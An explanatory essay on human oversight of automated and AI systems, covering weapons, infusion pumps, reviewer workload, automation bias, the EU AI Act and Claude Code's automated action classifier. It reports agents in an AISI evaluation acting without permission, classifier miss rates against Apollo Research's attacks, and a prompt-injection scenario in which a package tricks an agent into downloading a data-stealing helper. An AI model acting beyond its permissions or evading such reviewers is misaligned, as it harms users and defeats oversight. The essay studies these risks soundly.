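A person needs quick reactions only to exercise authority during the action. The student pilot could not exercise authority while he was unconscious, but pilots had been able to decide beforehand whether to fly with the system on. A pilot can also decide how early Auto GCAS should intervene, because it has a normal mode and a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. On Sheridan's scale, Auto GCAS acts at about level 7 during the dive, but the scale doesn't show that the pilot could have turned it off earlier.

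The drawback of setting limits in advance is that people have to do it without knowing the particular case. A commander might let Patriot fire automatically only at ballistic missiles, because they leave the least time for a decision. But the system had mistaken the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. A limit like this works only as well as the machine can detect when it applies, so the commander still depends on the machine's reliability.

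Reviewing a machine's actions afterward is too late to save an aircrew, so it is a poor substitute for a limit or a stop button where a single mistake can kill. It is more useful for frequent actions that each do little harm.

### The argument against a human gate

A human opponent can deliberately shorten the time a person has to react. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that requiring a person to approve each action can therefore become a disadvantage. AI can observe and analyse almost instantly, but the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person decides, so an opponent who removes that person can act much faster. The Defense Science Board made a related argument in 2016, when it listed faster decisions in time-critical operations among the military benefits of autonomy and urged the Department of Defense to stay ahead of its adversaries.

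The strongest evidence comes from computer security. The Zero Day Clock, run by a coalition of researchers, tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software vulnerability and the first known attack that uses it. According to The Cipher Brief, this time fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The projected time is one hour by the end of 2026 and one minute by 2028.

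Suppose an AI tool writes a repair in five minutes and a person then takes two hours to review it. When attackers needed a month, the review took up about 0.3% of the available time. If they need only an hour, the review delays the repair until after the attack has begun, and better training for the reviewer won't remove that delay.

These figures concern the first attack anywhere, and most organisations will not be the first target, so the figures don't show that every defender is in this position. The one-minute figure is a projection, not a measurement. Removing the review saves only the time the review takes, so a company that needs three days to install a repair will still be late.

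An unreviewed repair can also do more damage than an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

A defender can often keep most of the speed and still have a person review the repair. The company could let its software immediately disconnect a threatened computer for up to two hours while a person checks the proposed repair. As under the nuclear rule, the machine may add protection at once but needs a person for the riskier step. Disconnecting a computer can also cause harm, especially if an infusion pump depends on it.

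The Cipher Brief concedes that people should keep making most decisions and that reviewers still catch errors AI misses, and it doesn't call for a rush to full autonomy in lethal decisions. It also questions the purpose of a reviewer, who must either repeat all of the AI's work, losing much of the benefit of using AI, or not repeat it, losing much of the benefit of review. But a reviewer can be useful by checking one important fact independently. The Patriot crew needed to know whether a friendly aircraft was on its way home, and they could have checked that without redoing the radar analysis.

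For weapons, the argument from speed is most convincing in defence. A crew may have only seconds to save their ship from an incoming missile, whereas a commander planning an attack can often wait for better information, although waiting may mean losing an opportunity.

If both sides remove human approval, they also risk escalating a mistake before anyone notices it. Financial markets have had a milder version of this problem. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes, partly because automated trading programs were reacting to one another. An automatic five-second pause in one important futures market helped stop the fall, and prices largely recovered within about half an hour. Hobbs and colleagues give the stock market's "circuit breakers", which halt trading after large falls, as an example of a backup plan. These work because an exchange can impose a pause on all its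 traders, but no one has that authority over two armies at war.

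## Machines that do more than people can review

A nurse can usually take a minute to check a dose without harming the patient. But a ward with forty infusion pumps produces eight doses a minute, day and night, so a nurse who has to confirm them all falls further behind every minute. The problem here is the number of decisions, whereas a diving aircraft or an incoming missile requires a single decision faster than a person can make it.

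### How many reviewers a machine needs

The staff needed for review follow from three quantities:

reviewers needed = actions per hour × share sent for review × minutes per review / 60

The forty pumps make 480 adjustments an hour. If nurses confirm every one and take 15 seconds each time, they do 120 minutes of work every hour, so the ward needs two nurses on duty around the clock who do nothing else.

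AI agents can act much more often. Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each of which takes 60 actions an hour, such as editing a file or sending an email. If a person spends one minute reviewing each action, the company needs 200 reviewers, one for each agent, and saves little labour. If it sends only 5% of the actions for review, it needs 10 reviewers.

In practice it needs a few more, because requests arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average wait before a review starts is

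wait = minutes per review × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. A reviewer who gets 48 one-minute requests an hour is busy 80% of the time, and each request waits 4 minutes on average. With 57 requests an hour, the wait is 19 minutes, and with 60 the queue grows without limit. The reviewer can shorten it only by spending less time on each request.

Real systems already produce far more than one person can read. In August, METR (2026) reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take one person over 14 weeks of full-time work.

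### How often reviewers catch an error

A reviewer can read an action without noticing what is wrong with it, so

chance of catching an error = share of errors sent for review × detection rate

If the company reviews a random 5% of actions and its reviewers detect 90% of the errors in them, it catches 4.5% of all errors. It can have the same people review more actions, but they will then have less time for each and will probably detect a smaller share of the errors.

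Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its quality justifies, lowers the detection rate too. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that the bias depends on, among other things, the person's expertise, their knowledge of AI and how much work it takes to verify an output. Overly technical explanations from the AI can increase misplaced trust, even though explanations are meant to help.

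An experiment with 27 radiologists shows how large the effect may be. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked them to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made without one.

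Rare errors are also harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for particular objects, much as airport staff search luggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Someone reviewing a machine that seldom makes mistakes is likewise searching for something rare.

The most direct evidence on AI agents comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user to approve each action by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an approval request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

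Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to replace manual approval with an automated reviewer. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and developers might be more careful with their own code. Part of the decline could come from differences between testers, since those who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner. Even so, the detection rate would have to be several times higher in real work for this kind of approval to be a strong safeguard.

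If a nurse checking the worse infusion pump caught only 13.6% of its wrong doses instead of 90%, 86 wrong doses in 10,000 would reach patients instead of 10. A trained nurse with a patient to look after would presumably do better than the testers, but the hospital would have to measure how much better.

### Approval in everyday use

Many Claude Code users have taken steps to avoid its permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users approve 97% of the requests, but this alone is little evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

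Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks these users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, which would take them from in the loop to on the loop.

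This is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of safety oversight. Users most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is stopping a dangerous action. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

People seem to be less involved in more complex tasks. When other companies' agents used Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably overestimates, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

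Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, published in April 2026, that approval becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate" when people have to approve every action. Liability then shifts to reviewers who were never in a position to do the job well. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs an impact, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

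Amazon nevertheless added extra reviews by senior engineers to its own software development after a series of incidents linked to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had caused it by following advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal page. The extra reviews are consistent with AWS's warning as long as the senior engineers see few enough changes to read them properly.

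People do sometimes catch problems that nothing else would. According to Noqta (2026), agents in a July 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations without permission, and the institute found that in several cases success or failure had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

### What European law asks of human overseers

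The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Coding agents don't fall into this category just because they act alone, since it depends mainly on what a system is for. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law's text, developers must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

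- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in its operation or stop it

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them from their original dates of August 2026 and August 2027. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

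Nothing on this list requires a person to read every output. A stop button works as well for 10,000 decisions a day as for ten, and an overseer can monitor error rates without seeing each case. So a company can probably comply with most of Article 14 even when its system makes more decisions than people can review.

The power to override an output is harder to preserve, because overseers can use it only on outputs they have looked at. Suppose a hiring system rejects 9,900 of 10,000 applications. Spending five minutes on each rejected application would take 825 hours. If the company reads only the 100 that the system recommends, its overseer has the authority to reverse a wrongful rejection but no way to know that one occurred.

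Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement. In Volvo's test-track experiment, explicit instructions about the car's limits did not prevent crashes. The developer can include a similar warning, but the company using the system decides how many outputs each overseer has to handle. The Act requires that company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't set a maximum workload.

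It does come close to setting one for systems that identify people remotely by their face or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control. If each check takes three minutes, a system that produces 100 matches an hour needs 10 reviewers. An organisation with two reviewers can act on at most 20 matches an hour.

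### Reviewing fewer actions

Most remedies reduce the number of actions that reach a person. The table compares them for the company with 12,000 agent actions an hour, assuming that 12 of those actions are harmful. It uses Anthropic's detection rates for the testers (13.6%) and for its automated reviewer (89%). The other numbers are invented, including a 70% detection rate for people with more time.

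| Arrangement | Human reviews per hour | Minutes each | Reviewers | Harmful actions caught, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review of everything | 12,000 | 0.25 | 50 | 1.6 |
| Careful review of a random 5% | 600 | 2 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Careful review of the riskiest 5%, which contain 80% of the harmful actions | 600 | 2 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Careful review of the irreversible 0.8%, which contain half of the harmful actions | 96 | 5 | 8 | 4.2 |
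| Automated review of everything | 0 | – | 0 | 10.7 |

Random sampling prevents the least harm, but it is a good way to estimate how often the agents make errors. By the calculation for failure-free tests, showing that the error rate is at most one in 10,000 takes 30,000 sampled actions if reviewers notice every error, but about 220,000 if they notice only 13.6% of them.

A company can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting known errors, as Anthropic's experiment did. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should help reviewers stay alert, but checking the planted ones takes some of their time.

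Risk-based review does much better in the table, but only because the company is good at picking out risky actions. If the riskiest 5% of actions contained just 20% of the harmful ones, careful review would catch 1.7 of the 12, about as many as a quick look at everything. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting agents read data freely, having one person approve low-risk changes, and setting stricter rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It also recommends using fixed rules for the final decision on risk. A language model that reads the same web pages or files as the agent could read text an attacker wrote to make a dangerous request look harmless.

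However, fixed rules don't handle context well. A command that uploads code is routine if the code goes to the company's private store, but may be a serious leak if the store is public. A rule can check the destination only if someone thought to include that check.

People can also approve a type of action once and let later actions of that type go ahead without review. This saves many reviews, but the person decides before seeing the particular case. AWS advises keeping such approvals narrow and easy to revoke, but Claude Code users often make them broad. About half of those who use it from the command line have written rules that approve commands in advance, and many of these rules permit almost any program.

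Even fewer reviewers are needed if only irreversible actions require approval. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions on its general platform for software developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But someone has to notice a reversible mistake while it can still be undone. A deleted database is recoverable only if there is a backup, and a long series of reversible steps may together do irreparable damage. Anthropic's estimate doesn't cover such series because Claude classified each action separately.

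Another option is to review plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. They probably pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, although they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. An agent may also depart from a plan after the user approves it.

AWS now recommends that managers define in advance what the agents it sells may do and which data they may use. In December 2026, one of its engineers called this keeping people "on the loop", according to Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*. This is looser than the usual meaning of the term, since it would include a manager who sets limits and never looks at the agent again.

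Slower operation leaves the most control with people but makes agents less useful. If the company halves its agents' speed, it needs half as many reviewers at any one time. The review time per finished task stays the same, since 12,000 one-minute reviews take 200 hours whether the agents do the work in an hour or a week. The main benefit is that a faulty agent does less damage before someone notices.

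AWS normally calls for blocking an action if no reviewer answers in time. The agents then work only as fast as people can review, which puts pressure on reviewers to approve quickly. Letting actions go ahead unless someone objects keeps the agents working, but any action an overloaded reviewer doesn't get to is approved by default.

### Automated reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code for most individual and small-team subscribers. Before each action runs, a separate classifier checks whether it is irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

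In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 143. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked, and a classifier that blocked every command would have blocked all the dangerous ones. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, include a block, which suggests that false alarms aren't constant in normal use.

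Keeping the human reviewer alongside the classifier would have helped very little. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, the testers refused only 6. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Together, the testers and the classifier caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently hard for people too, much as independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

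Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different work.

The classifier did less well against deliberate attacks at first. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, that share fell to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so ordinary work should be easier for the classifier to judge.

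Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Anthropic models under automated review. But even without permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness.

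The programmer Simon Willison agrees that automated review is better than constant requests for approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a helper program before running tests. The request looks normal, but the helper steals the user's data. Willison doesn't see how an automated reviewer could prevent that. He would rather give agents no access to data or tools that could cause serious harm, which restricts the operating envelope instead of relying on anyone to judge each action.

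The reviewer may also share weaknesses with the agent. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* warns that two sessions of the same model can have the same blind spots, so it recommends using a different model for review where practical. But different models may also have learned from similar data, so a company would have to test how often they miss the same errors.

Automated review looks very different under the two meanings of autonomy. It probably makes the agent and its reviewer more reliable as a pair, so they need less human help. But it also transfers more control, because the company had already let one machine choose what to do and now lets another decide whether to allow it.

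People keep some authority over that second machine, because they can switch it off or add rules about actions it must never approve. But a rule works only if the classifier recognises the actions it covers. Engineers can't verify a learned classifier as they would a simple run-time monitor, so the company has to estimate the classifier's reliability from samples and repeat much of that work after an update.

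Fixed technical limits preserve human control more directly. If an agent doesn't have the password to a database, it can't use that password to delete the data, whatever the agent and its reviewer conclude. AWS treats such limits as the starting point for security, although it expects that specialised AI agents may eventually replace some of them. But a fixed limit also blocks useful actions nobody foresaw.

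A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already started without permission checks, so for many users the realistic alternative to automated review is no review. For those users, an imperfect check is an improvement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Automated review will also make requests for human approval rarer. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A user who gets one request after hours of silence may take it more seriously than the fiftieth in a row, but will know less about what the agent has been doing. Anthropic's experiment tested people who had to approve commands repeatedly, so the 13.6% figure may be a poor guide to how well people would judge a rare request.

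## Would a perfectly reliable machine still need human control?

Suppose a machine makes fewer mistakes than any person who could do its job. If people were kept in charge only because machines make mistakes, there is no longer a reason to keep them in charge. Anyone who still wants people in charge must care about something other than reliability.

The answer depends on what "perfectly reliable" means. It could mean that a machine is better than people but still makes occasional mistakes, or that it always follows its specification, as the Mars Polar Lander's software did when it shut down the engines too early. It could also mean that the machine never does anything a well-informed person would call a mistake. This last meaning is the most generous and the most useful for separating the views. The thought experiment also assumes that everyone knows how good the machine is, because someone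 who wants a stop button on the grounds that no test can prove perfection is still making an argument about reliability.

### When checking does more harm than good

A machine doesn't have to be perfect before a human check becomes harmful, because people who can correct a wrong decision can also spoil a right one. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that a person catches, and f the share of its correct decisions that the person changes by mistake. Then

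errors prevented per decision = e × c − (1 − e) × f

Suppose that the nurse catches nine in ten of the infusion pump's wrong doses, as before, and wrongly changes one correct dose in 1,000. Over 10,000 doses, the results are:

| Pump's error rate | Wrong doses the nurse stops | Right doses the nurse spoils |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 9.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 10 |
| None | 0 | 10 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the nurse's confirmation stops reducing harm once the pump's error rate falls below about 1 in 900. If a spoiled dose does only a tenth as much harm, perhaps because someone soon corrects it, the threshold is about 1 in 9,000, and the better pump's error rate is still slightly below that. On reliability alone, the hospital should let that pump act without confirmation.

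### Arkin's case for autonomous weapons

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, applies similar reasoning to killing in war. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The main moral question about who should make lethal decisions is how often those decisions wrongly kill people or break the laws of war.
2. Autonomous weapons could eventually make such mistakes less often than human soldiers.
3. If they do, armies may use them, and may even be obliged to.

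To support the second step, Arkin points out that a robot doesn't get tired, frightened or angry, and can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot in self-defence. He has also cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about a tenth of soldiers and Marines admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Human soldiers are therefore not a very demanding standard. *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (Battaglia, 2026) lists further benefits that Arkin claims, such as more precise targeting and fewer soldiers in danger.

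A common reply is that, for the foreseeable future, robots will not be able to tell combatants from civilians or judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military gain. That may well be right, but it is an objection only to the second step, which is assumed to be true in the thought experiment. Opponents who rely on this reply should drop their objection if engineers build robots that can do both. Anyone who would still object must reject the first step.

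### Three jobs for a human

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argued in 2020 that human control over weapons must meet three requirements to be meaningful. In Battaglia's summary, it must stop malfunctions from causing harm, make it possible to attribute responsibility, and ensure that humans make decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. These requirements depend on reliability to very different degrees.

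| Job | If the weapon errs less than people | If it never errs |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping malfunctions | Remains only if people catch more errors than they cause | Disappears |
| Fixing responsibility | Remains for every error | Remains for justified harm and for the decision to use the weapon |
| Keeping decisions with moral agents | Remains | Remains |

A weapon that never malfunctions may still need a stop control. Suppose a commander sends it to attack a column of tanks, and the warring governments agree on a ceasefire ten minutes later. The weapon is working perfectly, but its orders are out of date. Its designers could make it respond to the ceasefire, but people would still be controlling it, through their governments' agreement instead of a button.

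Responsibility is harder to assign when an autonomous weapon kills a prisoner than when a soldier murders one. A court can try the soldier, but nobody may have intended or been able to foresee what the weapon did, and punishing the weapon is pointless. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Greater reliability makes such cases rarer, but it doesn't make them easier to resolve.

Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 20 people in a campaign and autonomous weapons would wrongly kill two. Even if courts could hold someone responsible for all 20 deaths but for neither of the two, it is hard to believe that 18 more people should die so that someone can be blamed. A government can also reduce this gap in responsibility by deciding beforehand who must investigate such deaths and pay compensation, although paying compensation isn't the same as being guilty.

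A weapon that never kills anyone wrongly would leave no wrongful deaths to answer for, but it could still kill civilians, because the laws of war permit some attacks in which the attacker expects civilians to die. The families of those civilians may want to know why the attack was worth those deaths, and someone has to be able to answer them. The person who ordered the attack can do this without having approved each shot.

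The third job doesn't depend on error at all. Battaglia defends the view that it is wrong to give machines authority over life and death, however advanced they become. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Only someone who can recognise the victim as a person and answer to others for the decision may decide to kill.
2. A machine can't do either, however accurate it is.
3. So people may not hand that decision to a machine.

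For the first step, Battaglia draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who holds that moral obligations arise from demands that people can make on one another. To be responsible, an agent has to understand such a demand and respond to it, for example with a justification or remorse. For the second, she uses Robert Brandom's idea that responsible agents take part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. A program may produce a sentence that looks like a justification, but in Battaglia's view producing it doesn't commit the program to anything.

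The first step also applies to artillery crews, who routinely fire at coordinates without seeing who is there and so don't recognise their victims as individuals either. If that makes artillery wrong, the argument condemns far more than autonomous weapons. But if it is enough that a commander considered the people in the area and decided to attack, a commander might do the same before releasing an autonomous weapon.

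The likely victims might also disagree with the argument. A civilian choosing between a soldier who wrongly shoots one person in 100 and a machine that wrongly shoots one in 1,000 would have good reason to choose the machine. The decision itself could still be wrong, but holding that view may mean asking the people it is supposed to respect to accept a higher risk of being wrongly shot.

### Tracking and tracing

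In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control that doesn't require a person to approve each action. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will. In one of Fischer's examples, a learner steers a car to the right while an instructor with a second set of controls lets her. The instructor would have stopped her from steering anywhere else, but she still controls the turn in the sense that matters for responsibility, because of how the turn came about. Control therefore doesn't always require the power to change the outcome.

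Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to machines with two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the machine's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** what the machine does must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

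A weapon system can have a human in the loop for every strike and still fail both tracking and tracing. For example, an operator might see a recommended target every 20 seconds, with a confidence score and a button marked "approve". The software doesn't check for civilians, and the operator has no time to. If a family moves into the building, neither will respond to that fact, so the system fails tracking. If the operator also has no idea how the software picks targets, and nobody further up understands it any better, the system fails tracing too.

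A US delegation made a similar point at international talks on weapons. It said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little if any judgment over the use of force, and that automation can itself put human judgment into practice (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in how the machine performs.

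Auto GCAS, which pulls a diving fighter out of danger, is a good example of automation that carries out human judgment. Its timing follows pilots' sense of when to pull up, and its engineers understand its behaviour, so it nearly meets both conditions even when the pilot is unconscious. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, had to approve or stop attacks based on classifications they could barely check.

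Tracking looks a lot like reliability with a better specification, because a weapon that never does anything a well-informed person would call a mistake must respond correctly to civilians, surrender and ceasefires. But tracking also covers cases that haven't happened. A pump might have a perfect record only because every patient so far had a similar illness. It would then pass a test that counts errors without really responding to patients' needs.

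Counting errors can't establish tracing, as it can tracking. An army could find a perfectly accurate weapon in an abandoned laboratory and use it without anyone understanding how it works. The weapon might satisfy tracking, but nobody would be in a position to answer for what it did. To satisfy tracing, the army would have to train someone to understand the weapon and appoint them to answer for it, which wouldn't change its accuracy.

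A practical weakness of the account is that the people involved may have conflicting reasons. A commander may want a weapon to fire quickly, while a military lawyer wants it to wait for confirmation. Tracking alone doesn't determine whose reasons should take priority, so someone with authority has to decide before engineers can build the answer into the machine.

### The moral crumple zone

One way to close a responsibility gap is to put a person beside the machine and make that person responsible. That person may then become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. According to The Straits Times, she thought this could happen by accident or on purpose.

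A responsibility gap leaves nobody who can fairly be blamed, while in a moral crumple zone nearly all the blame falls on someone who deserves none or only some of it. The Tempe crash is a mixed case. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was watching a television show, so she deserved some of the blame. But she hadn't decided to suppress emergency braking, to reduce the crew to one person, or to leave the recordings from the car unreviewed.

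Tracing is a useful test for such arrangements. A company passes only if the responsible person understands the machine and could reasonably have influenced the outcome, even if only at the design stage. Naming an operator in a contract isn't enough. A nearly perfect machine makes the test harder to pass in one respect, because its operator will be badly out of practice.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

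US policy on autonomous weapons contains both kinds of argument. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current published text of Directive 3000.09, still counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself once activated, even when an operator can override it. The definition does not include accuracy, so a weapon would remain autonomous if its error rate doubled or fell to zero.

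A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual targets or a specific group, such as a formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank doesn't count as a specific group. A missile sent to destroy "those six tanks" is semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any tank of that model in the valley is autonomous, even if the same six tanks are the only ones there. The directive doesn't apply to mines, so it doesn't settle whether a landmine is autonomous.

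Designers of both kinds of weapon must allow what the directive calls "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not specify a minimum level or require a person to approve each shot. Firlej and Taeihagh explain that the United States prefers "judgment" to "control" because "control" might suggest constant human input. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing the area, time limit and type of target before launch.

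The directive also sets detailed reliability requirements. A weapon must go through realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts to it, and the services must test it again after changes. It must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. This resembles tracking, except that the standard is mostly the commander's intention. A weapon that carries out an unlawful order exactly still does what the commander intended. The directive deals with that danger separately by requiring the people who authorise, direct or operate weapons to obey the law of war.

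Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The officials must check that testing has assessed the weapon's reliability and that its design, instructions and training allow appropriate human judgment. A perfect test record would therefore satisfy only part of the review. Some supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against incoming missiles or other equipment are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

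Descriptions of this policy often make it sound stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Department statement that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this in the usual sense of the phrase, because an autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further input. The same statement places responsibility on the operator and the chain of command rather than the software. That rule is sensible if those people understand the weapon, but it can create a moral crumple zone if they don't.

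Software that recommends targets raises the same difficulty. If an operator merely presses "approve" on a recommendation and then fires a guided missile, the missile still counts as semi-autonomous under the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the military should treat the whole software-driven process of finding and attacking targets as a weapon system in its own right. Reviewers would then examine the software that does most of the choosing as well as the missile.

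It is also unclear how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of its more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage, but formal human authority over a machine is of little use if nobody monitors what it does.

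In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July and called for clearer definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and lethal autonomous weapons.

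### Anthropic and the Department of War

In February 2026, a dispute became public between Anthropic and the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Department of Defense. The Department wanted to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a statement on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced models weren't reliable enough for them and that the necessary oversight and safeguards didn't exist yet. He added that Anthropic had offered to help make the technology more reliable, but that the Department hadn't accepted. He objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values.

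Sean Parnell, the Department's spokesman, said the Department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for weapons without human involvement. He added that it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over the military's decisions and moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

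The memorandum of June 2026 requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but according to Fudan University, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations links this requirement to the dispute.

| Argument | Made by | Type | If the AI never made a mistake |
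|---|---|---|---|
| Current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic | Reliability | Disappears |
| Such weapons need better oversight and safeguards | Anthropic | Mostly reliability | Remains only for harm that isn't an error |
| AI should not carry out mass domestic surveillance | Anthropic | Authority | Remains |
| The military, not a company, should make operational decisions | The Department | Authority | Remains |
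| No company should be able to disable military AI | White House | Both | Remains |

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is therefore much closer to Arkin's position than to Battaglia's. Amodei's main argument would no longer apply if a model were reliable enough, but Battaglia would still object. Greater reliability would strengthen Amodei's argument about surveillance, because a government that spies on its citizens becomes more dangerous when its software makes fewer mistakes.

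The Department's main argument also depends little on how well Claude works, because it concerns which people should have authority over the machine. It would apply equally to a company that wanted to restrict a perfectly reliable missile. Parnell denied that the Department wanted weapons without human involvement, which made the practical disagreement about weapons look small. But "human involvement" could mean approving every target or just launching the weapon, and the directive permits both.

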